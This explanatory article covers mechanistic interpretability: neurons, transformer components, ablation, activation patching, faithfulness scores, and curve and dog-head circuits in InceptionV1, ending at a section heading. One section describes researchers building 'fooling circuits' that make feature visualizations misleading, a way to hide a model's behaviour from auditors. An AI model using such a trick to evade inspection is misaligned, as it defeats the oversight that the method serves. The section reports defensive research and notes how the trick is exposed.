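# Explaining neural networks by circuits and by single units

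## Two ways to explain a network, by single units and by circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically to improve the outputs. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but not the weights, so a finished network can label photographs or answer questions without even its makers knowing the steps it follows. Researchers have tried to work out these steps in two main ways. Some study one part of the network at a time to find out what it responds to. Others look for circuits, which are sets of parts and the connections through which they jointly compute something.

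The circuit approach grew out of the single-unit approach. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to a series of articles on visualizing the features inside image classifiers, which began in 2017 and led to a research programme on circuits in 2020. Researchers then applied the idea to language models.

### Neurons, layers and features

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function f. The result is the neuron's activation:

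a = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

A common choice for f is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) take a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its weighted sum is 0.87, which ReLU would leave unchanged. An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and one with a negative weight inhibits it.

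Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs of the next layer. In most image classifiers the layers are convolutional, which means the network applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The connection between two such neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, instead of a single number.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's ear. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature, but a feature can also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. If three neurons have activations 3, 1 and 0, and the direction has weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0, then the feature's value is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the first of the articles on picturing features, added a "black and white" neuron to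 a "mosaic" neuron and found that the images that produced the highest sum were black-and-white mosaics. Directions matter because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated, and because networks may represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons (the superposition hypothesis). A unit is any single part of a network that gets its own description, whether a neuron, a direction or some larger component.

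### The parts of a transformer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a kind of network that works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron:

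h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

As Barez and colleagues point out, unrolling these two lines shows that the stream at any depth is the token's code plus everything earlier components have added. A component in layer 2 can therefore affect one in layer 20 directly. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

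Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query", compares it with a "key" at every position up to that one, and converts the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the "values" at those positions and adds a transformed version of the average to the current position's stream. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of ordinary neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a non-linear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by that activation, to the stream. Because the non-linear function acts on MLP neurons one by one, it makes some sense to ask what a single neuron stands for. The residual stream has no non-linear function acting on its numbers one by one, so features there can lie along any direction.

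*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a small made-up example of how parts of a network work together. A model has to continue "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". One MLP neuron in the second layer then responds to the mixture of the two words at that position and raises the logit for "Prize".

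### Describing one unit at a time

The simplest way to find out what a unit does is to run the network on a large dataset, record the unit's activation on every input, and look at the inputs with the highest activations, called the unit's strongest dataset examples. If a neuron's strongest examples are all images of balls, it probably detects balls.

Feature visualization creates an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron, rather than searching for an existing one. It starts from an image of random noise and uses calculus to find how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces an image full of fine-grained static that activates the neuron strongly but never occurs in real photographs. The remedies in *Feature Visualization*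 include penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, and slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image between steps so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. A second, generative model can also steer the search towards realistic images. This gives the best-looking pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts of them came from the network under study.

Dataset examples and optimized images can be used to check each other. Dataset examples show a range of natural cases, but a feature they share may only occur alongside whatever excites the neuron. Every pattern in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation, but optimization tends to return one extreme case. For one neuron, it produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When *Feature Visualization* optimized for several images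 that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so fur seemed a better description. The strongest dataset examples broadly supported this description, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

Neither method is safe to use alone. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. They add that top examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction. Some critics of optimized images have found that natural examples help people more.

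### What a circuit is

Even if a neuron is correctly labeled as a fur detector, the label does not explain how the network computes the neuron's response from earlier units or how later units use it. Dataset examples and feature visualization address only what the neuron responds to. Circuits are meant to explain the computation and the later use, both of which involve connections between units. Studying a single neuron can also reveal something about its use, since one can disable it and see how the network's output changes. This test can show that the neuron matters to the output, but not which later units pass the effect along or what they do with it.

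*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the circuits programme, defines a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. The nodes are neurons or directions. An edge connects two nodes if they are in adjacent layers, and its weight is the weight between them in the original network. For two directions, that weight combines the neuron-to-neuron weights according to the directions. Under this definition, anyone who knows what the nodes stand for can read a circuit off the trained network without running it.

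Transformers do not fit that definition well. Any component can influence any later one through the residual stream, so edges need not join adjacent layers. The information that passes from one position to another also depends on the attention weights, which the model computes anew for each text. The definition now in use is therefore broader. Barez and colleagues start with the network's computational graph, a diagram of every component and where its output goes. They define a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes and edges together contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. A node may be a whole MLP, one attention head or a single feature, and an edge represents any flow of information from one node to another.

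Because the definition allows this freedom, the word "circuit" no longer specifies how detailed the description is or how much behaviour it covers. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of work. In one, researchers study a capability by collecting many prompts that exercise it and looking for components that reproduce the behaviour across all of them. In the other, they study how a model arrived at its answer to one prompt. Several different circuits can also account for the same behaviour, so the definition doesn't guarantee a single right answer.

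### An exclusive-or network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows why the connections matter. Exclusive-or is the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron of the simple kind then under study could compute it. Two layers can. Jurafsky and Martin give this solution, which they take from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

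h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we label each hidden neuron by the input that activates it most. Of the four possible inputs, (1,1) activates both h1 and h2 most, so both neurons would get the label "both inputs are on". The network outputs 0 on (1,1), but a reader of the labels might guess that it detects exactly that input.

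Recording all the activations, instead of only the highest ones, would show that h1 counts how many inputs are 1 and that h2 is active only when both are. This description is better, but it still does not determine what the pair computes. With the same two neurons, the network would compute "or" if the last line were y = h1 − h2, and "and" if it were y = h2. The hidden neurons have the same preferred inputs in all three networks. The original network computes exclusive-or because h2 has a weight of −2 in the output. When both inputs are 1, h1 is 2 and the second neuron subtracts 2, so the output is 0.

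The single-unit approach also works on y, since y is a unit too. Listing the inputs that activate it gives (0,1) and (1,0), which is exclusive-or. But the list does not show how the network computes this, by counting the ones and then cancelling the count when it reaches two.

A circuit explanation also depends on good descriptions of its units. Someone who knew only the weights 1 and −2, and not what h1 and h2 respond to, couldn't tell what the last step does. If h1 detected fur and h2 detected wheels, the same weights would mean that fur counts in favour of some label and wheels count twice as heavily against it. Olah and colleagues write that in real networks, too, individual weights become meaningful "once you understand what features they're connecting together". If the descriptions of the units are wrong or muddled, the explanation of the circuit will be too.

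### Ablation and activation patching

Nobody can read every connection in a network with billions of weights, so researchers find out which parts matter by interfering with them. The oldest method is ablation, which removes a part's contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because an activation of 0 has no special meaning inside a network.

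The choice between zero and mean ablation affects the result even in the exclusive-or network. Zero ablation of h2 leaves y = h1, so the outputs for the four inputs in the table become 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is the number of inputs equal to 1. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25, so mean ablation gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Both methods show that h2 matters, and both produce the largest error at (1,1), but zero ablation leaves the other three outputs correct, while mean ablation makes each of them 0.5 too low.

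Ablation is blunt, because a part may carry several kinds of information and ablation deletes them all. Activation patching swaps in an activation from another input instead. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, here "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Choose the activations to test, for instance the output of one MLP.
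3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones and let everything after them compute as normal.
5. Record how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for every other part of interest.

A large shift means the part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Parts that detect that the prompt is in English, or that it asks for a location, show no effect, because both prompts share those features. The method is therefore precise, but each result holds only for the contrast the experimenter chose.

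Patched outputs usually fall between the two original ones, but not always. In the exclusive-or network, suppose we save the activations from (1,0), where the output is 1, and patch them into a run on (1,1), where it is 0. Overwriting h2 alone gives 2 − 0 = 2, overwriting h1 alone gives 1 − 2 = −1, and overwriting both gives 1. The separate effects, +2 and −1, add up to the full change of +1, but testing only one of the neurons would give a misleading picture of the network.

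The direction of the swap matters as well. Suppose the clean prompt is "Nobel Peace" and the corrupted one is a pair of random words. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") tests which parts are necessary for the behaviour. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented model, corrupting the head, the neuron or the code for either word breaks the prediction of "Prize", so all of them are necessary. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests which parts are enough to restore the behaviour. Restoring the neuron alone works, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Restoring only the head fails, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". When either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone, noising just one changes nothing, because the other still produces it, while denoising finds both.

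An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Researchers test an edge of a circuit with path patching, which lets the substituted activation reach only one chosen later component. They can then tell whether component A affects component C directly or only through B, which patching whole components can miss.

### The faithfulness score

These experiments identify parts of the network that seem to matter. To test whether those parts together form the circuit, researchers ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The usual measure is the logit difference, the gap between the scores for two candidate answers, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives, partly because a component that raises both scores equally leaves it unchanged. It can mislead when a patch damages the model in a way that lowers the wrong answer's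 score, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

With m for this measure, averaged over a set of prompts, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

If the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, ablating every component leaves 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 3.3, then the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. Subtracting the 0.5 ensures that an empty circuit scores 0. Without the subtraction, it would score 0.5 / 4.0, or about 0.13. The same paper also measures completeness, which is the same ratio computed with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model kept. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour.

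The full network trivially has a faithfulness of 1, so a circuit's score can be interpreted only alongside the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, therefore measures faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% of a model's components up to all of them.

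The score can exceed 1, even though 0.8 looks like a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies how models handle temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports one circuit that scored 3.48. A circuit can outperform the full model because some components consistently push against the right answer, and leaving them out strengthens the preference for it. Whether 3.48 is a good score depends on the purpose, so *MIB* reports two numbers. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other penalizes any departure from the full model's behavior, in either direction. The second is more relevant to explaining a network, since a circuit that outperforms the model does not describe what the model does.

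The score also depends on technical choices in how it is measured. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or how the prompt is corrupted could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-scored a published circuit and got consistently lower faithfulness when ablating all the edges outside it instead of all the nodes outside it. The edge test is stricter because it also cuts connections between the circuit's own nodes that the explanation does not mention.

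## Curve and dog-head detectors, where the weights show what pictures do not

The exclusive-or network has two hidden neurons, while InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, has about 10,000 neurons. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into a thousand categories, around a hundred of which are dog breeds. Nobody trained it to find curves or heads, but Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to each, and used the weights to check whether those neurons really did.

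Nearly everyone accepts that networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubt that a neuron can stand for an ear or a face. Olah and colleagues began with curve detectors because they fall between these cases. They offer seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves. Four need only activations, and use optimized images, dataset examples, artificial drawings, and photographs rotated step by step. The other three need the weights, and concern how earlier units produce the neuron's response, which later units use it, and whether someone who understands the mechanism can rebuild it by setting the weights by hand.

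### What the curve neurons respond to

InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them (*Curve Detectors*, 2020).

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the objective rewarded differences between the images. This is good evidence against a neuron having two equally strong and unrelated preferences. It doesn't show what the neuron responds to at lower activations, so the researchers also ran one neuron, 3b:379, on the ImageNet photographs. It was active in 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves turned more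 than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly were curves.

But weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that caused them. To judge how much this matters, *Curve Detectors* multiplies each level of activation by its frequency, which gives that level's contribution to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 10% of images and 50 on 0.5% of them. The strong activations are twenty times rarer, but they contribute 0.25 to the average, while the weak ones contribute 0.1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

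*Curve Detectors* attributes the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. This explanation has some support, because when the researchers visualized which earlier neurons had contributed to an activation, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. Still, 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise, and the only labeller was an author who knew what the neuron was supposed to detect.

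Drawings give cleaner evidence than photographs, since a photograph of a curve usually also shows an object such as a clock or a plate. Simple drawn curves raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles activated the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

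In the rotation test, each neuron's response faded as the photograph turned and the next neuron's response rose. The ten neurons cover most orientations but leave gaps, two of them large, partly because other neurons in the layer respond to curves in two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. These detectors fill gaps that the single neurons leave, and inspecting neurons one at a time could not have revealed them.

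### How the weights assemble a curve

A curve detector in mixed3b gets its main inputs from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5×5 grid of convolutional weights connects an early curve detector to a later one. When both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later detector therefore becomes active when the early one responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer curve. Olah and colleagues call these short pieces tangent curves.

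Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the same arc. Those with a slightly different orientation have positive weights that are stronger at the end of the arc they fit better.

With this arrangement, the later neuron's response depends on where the pieces of curve are and which way they bend, not only on how many there are. In a made-up example, five of the grid's 25 cells form an arch and have a weight of 1, and the other twenty have a weight of −0.2. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at each cell of the arch and 0 elsewhere, the later neuron receives 5. If the same five pieces lie outside the arch, it receives 5 × (−0.2) = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Suppose a second early detector, for the opposite orientation, has a weight of −1 on the arch. If it also has an activation of 1 at two of the arch's cells, the total drops from 5 to 3.

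The weights also help show whether the neuron responds to anything else. Photographs can't settle this, because the neuron might respond to something rare that none of them contains. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights of a second major cause of activation, though they do not rule out a rare one. They also could not explain the role of many of the neuron's smaller weights. The published grids are a simplification too, since they show the product of two successive sets of weights and leave out the ReLU between them.

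The connections out of the curve detectors fit the same account. Neurons in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces take input from them in the way one would expect of units that detect curved shapes.

### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

The seventh argument is the most demanding test of the explanation. If researchers understand how the network detects curves, they should be able to write weights that do the same without copying the trained ones. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*.

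*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), a philosopher's study of what such explanations consist of, describes how researchers worked backwards from the curve detectors. They drew the strongest connections into each neuron, with pictures of the units those connections came from. They sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and summarized the circuit as a sequence. Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges at one orientation, feed rough line detectors. These feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the final curve detectors. The researchers then took a blank network and set its weights to follow this sequence. According to *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a conference talk, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers.

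The researchers compared the two networks by showing both the same drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* concludes that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues had already written that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), an independent review, judges that the rebuilt circuit reproduced the main findings from the trained one. These statements describe a resemblance without measuring it. A correlation between the two sets of responses would be more informative. The accuracy of InceptionV1 with the hand-set neurons in place of its own would be better still, because it would also test the responses that matter to the rest of the network.

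Even so, this is a demanding test, because a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to yield a working curve detector after five layers of hand-written numbers. The test shows that the mechanism is enough to produce the main response, but the trained neurons may also do other things that drawn curves could hardly reveal.

Nanda points out another limit in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. The curve circuit ends at a neuron in the middle of the network rather than at the model's answer, so it is not end-to-end. It does not show how much curve detection contributes to recognizing a teapot, for example.

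### Two pathways for a dog's head

Higher up in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Optimized images and dataset examples support the label "dog head in any pose", but at least two different mechanisms could produce such a neuron. The network might detect eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in roughly the same region and add them up, regardless of their arrangement. Or it might recognize heads in particular poses and then combine the results.

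The weights support the second possibility. For three layers the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the contrast between the two directions. Within each pathway, the units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. In the last step, both pathways excite a unit that responds to a head facing either way. Its excitatory regions for the two pathways extend from the centre towards different sides, so that the snout ends up in the same place.

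A simplified model shows the difference. Let l be the evidence for the parts of a head arranged to face left, and r the evidence for the arrangement facing right:

left = ReLU(l − r)

right = ReLU(r − l)

head = left + right

A neuron that only adds up the evidence would instead compute jumble = l + r. If the parts of a face are scattered at random, they fit both arrangements equally badly, say 0.5 each.

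| Image | l | r | head | jumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered parts of a dog's face | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons get the same label on the first three kinds of image, the kinds found in photographs. An experimenter could tell these two formulas apart from activations alone by making images of scattered faces. But a neuron that stayed inactive on scattered faces might still have a single, flexible template for a head. Only the connections show that there are two pathways that inhibit each other.

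The jumble is a serious possibility, and the one sceptics would have predicted. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers trained on ImageNet tended to go by texture when texture and shape conflicted. They classified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a "bag-of-features" network, which scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores without using their positions. It classified ImageNet photographs surprisingly well. If a network can do this without knowing how the patches are arranged, a supposed dog-head neuron may well be a fur detector. Olah and colleagues remark that researchers lack clear language even for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates with the object.

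The dog-head circuit shows that at least some neurons in InceptionV1 depend on the arrangement of parts. The network learned to separate left-facing heads from right-facing ones, although detecting the parts in any arrangement would have been simpler. This does not refute the results on texture, which concern a network's final label, because a network could contain this circuit and still rely mostly on fur to produce that label. Olah and colleagues also mention more direct connections through which parts of a head reach the later detectors without passing through the left and right pathways.

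### Predicting the effect of an edit

Olah and colleagues argue that circuits make interpretability falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, and if the prediction fails, the explanation is wrong. They promised to test their theory of the dog-head circuit this way in a later article.

In one such edit, described in Olah's talk, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as the theory predicts. The slides give no error rates, and no comparison with animals facing left or with the removal of some other detector, so the size and specificity of the effect are unknown. The edit is also crude, because deleting a detector tests whether it matters, while the interesting part of the theory is that the pathways inhibit each other. A sharper test would remove only the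 inhibitory weights and check whether scattered or two-headed images then activate the final unit. Distill, the online journal that published the circuits work, lists nine articles in the series, none of them devoted to dog heads. The rebuilt curve detectors are a better example of a circuit explanation put to a test it could have failed.

### Networks altered to mislead feature visualization

All of this work relied on feature visualization. Olah compares the pictures to variable names because researchers use them to keep track of what each neuron stands for while reading the weights.

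Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures can be completely wrong. They added a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. It contains an existing neuron F that responds to feathers, a neuron D that responds to donuts, and a new classifier E that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during feature visualization. With a large constant k, the rest of the circuit amounts to

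B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k = 100, F = 3 and D = 5. On a natural image, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 3, and A behaves exactly like the feather neuron. On a synthetic image, E is 0, so B is 5, C is 0, and A behaves like the donut neuron. Feature visualization starts from noise, which E classifies as synthetic, so it maximizes the donut neuron throughout and produces a picture of a donut, even though A never responds to donuts in real photographs.

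Geirhos and colleagues repeated this for every unit in the last layer, which let them shuffle the pictures among the units or make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. Shuffling the pictures lowered accuracy on ImageNet slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier E is wrong 0.5% of the time. A second method uses no classifier and instead adds units that stay inactive on natural images and become active only at the extreme activations that optimization reaches. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same picture and left accuracy unchanged.

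These networks prove that a feature visualization can be unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. They are not evidence that training produces such circuits by itself. They matter most for auditing, where a company might have a motive to disguise its model, and Geirhos and colleagues advise regulators not to rely on feature visualization. In this case, anyone who traced the inputs of A would discover the trick, because they would find the donut neuron and the classifier. Natural dataset examples would also expose it, because they would show feathers.

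Geirhos and colleagues also ran a separate check on an unaltered InceptionV1. If an optimized "cat" image explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats in the layers before the output. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. Optimized images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. So a picture of what excites a unit most can be a poor guide to how the network processes a photograph. But the check used class units in the last layer, whose pictures have to pass through the whole network. The result may not apply to curve detectors, which are a few layers from the input.

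Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well feature visualization can predict a unit's response to other inputs. At best, the method finds the inputs where the unit's activation is highest and lowest, together with the activations there. Someone who knows only these can guess the midpoint of the two activations for every other input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualization guarantees a smaller maximum error, because another network can share both extremes and behave differently everywhere else. It is also impossible to guarantee a correct prediction of which extreme a new image's activation will be closer to. Such guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

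This theorem covers the worst case and applies to someone who has only the optimized images. The researchers who studied curve detectors also had labelled photographs, drawings and weights. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, always alongside other methods, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

### Motifs, and the same features in other models

If every circuit were different, explaining a whole network would be hopeless, because ten neurons alone take months. Olah and colleagues hoped that a few patterns would recur. They call such patterns motifs, a term from systems biology for a small arrangement that appears repeatedly in a large network.

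The curve detectors show a motif called equivariance. The ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of each other, and their weights rotate with them, so an explanation of one covers the others with little extra work. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a less expected family that fits the same pattern, fifteen neurons in the layer before the curve detectors that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Olah and colleagues think these neurons help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

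The dog-head circuit shows another motif, which Olah and colleagues call unioning over cases, in which the network detects several versions of a thing separately and then combines them. A third motif is superposition, as when InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Inhibition between rival pathways may also be common. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* hypothesizes that networks need this inhibition to settle conflicts between circuits for different categories. The paper found that the circuits for two categories could share less than 1% of their parts or more than 99%.

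Motifs would be even more useful if different networks learned the same circuits, a hypothesis known as universality. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet), and some such low-level features also formed in models trained on photographs of places rather than ImageNet. Biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. Olah and colleagues call their own evidence anecdotal, and it mostly concerns features rather than circuits. Showing that circuits are universal would require finding the same weights between the same features in each network. Matching activations are not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same photographs.

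The modest form of the hypothesis is that similar models trained on similar data and tasks tend to arrive at similar solutions. Nanda thinks a bolder form is probably false, namely that there is a limited family of important circuits that researchers could catalogue once and for all.

Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had people annotate 6,600 features from several such models and found curve detectors among them. Finding the same feature in such a different design is evidence for universal features. It is a separate question whether transformers build curve detectors from tangent curves, since a detector that draws on attention between patches could work quite differently.

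### Finding vision circuits automatically

Since 2020, researchers have mostly tried to replace the manual search with an algorithm. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes connections from an image classifier while preserving the response of a chosen feature, and traces the remaining connections back towards the pixels. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for several smaller circuits, each tied to a particular visual concept, instead of one large one.

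Vision transformers are harder to explain with circuits, because attention lets every patch affect every other, and a circuit with all these connections is too large to read. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* deals with this by replacing the model's computations with a simpler account in terms of features in the residual stream.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) keeps the model's original components as nodes and searches for the residual-stream connections that are sufficient for the model to recognize a class. It uses activation patching, which needs pairs of inputs that are harder to make with images than with text. Replacing "Louvre" with "Colosseum" in a sentence is easier than swapping an object in a photograph, and covering the object with a grey rectangle would give the model an input unlike anything in its training. The method therefore constructs a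 second image that lacks evidence of the object but avoids such artefacts. It checks the circuits by intervening on them to steer the model's behaviour, which is closer to the test by editing that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

An algorithm can also return a circuit that works on the images used to find it but fails on slightly different ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows such circuits in a traffic-sign classifier, alongside circuits of similar size that provably withstand small changes to the image. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also seeks guarantees of stability.

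These methods cover whole classes in modern networks, which nobody could do by hand, but they explain less than the curve researchers did. A list of sufficient connections shows where the network recognizes a class. Someone still has to work out what the units represent and why the weights between them have the values they do, which took months for the curve detectors.

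## The cat-and-car neuron and whether one neuron has one meaning

Naming a unit is easiest when it responds to one thing, as the curve detectors mostly do. Many neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1 seemed to respond to several. The most famous is 4e:55, neuron 55 in the layer mixed4e. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* optimized several different images to activate this neuron and got cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the possibility that it was responding to some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because the optimized images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

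The neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity. Anthropic (2023) cited it when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved from neurons to features learned by sparse autoencoders. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 essay, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron.

### Why mixed meanings are worse for circuits

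A single-unit account can describe a polysemantic neuron accurately, if clumsily, by listing what the neuron responds to. A circuit account is harder to give because it also has to interpret the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can consider them separately because the network has only one weight for all of them.

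Suppose 4e:55 had a weight of +2 into a later neuron that responds to kittens and garages. The weight might exist because cat faces are evidence for kittens or because car fronts are evidence for garages. It also makes cat faces count as evidence for garages, which may be a side effect that other neurons correct. The weight would be +2 in every case. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible readings.

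### The car detector that feeds dog neurons

Olah and colleagues also found a circuit in which a feature with its own neuron in one layer seemed to be spread across polysemantic neurons in the next. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car detector that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally specific car detector. Instead, the car detector connects strongly to several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

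Olah and colleagues used this circuit to introduce superposition as a way for the network to save neurons. Photographs rarely show a car and a dog in the same place, so later layers could usually distinguish the two from the combination of active neurons. On this view, a polysemantic neuron is part of a code that nobody can decode by looking at one neuron.

The idea relies on the fact that a layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network that gives each feature one of these directions can represent more features than the layer has neurons, but the features interfere with each other somewhat.

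### The toy models of superposition

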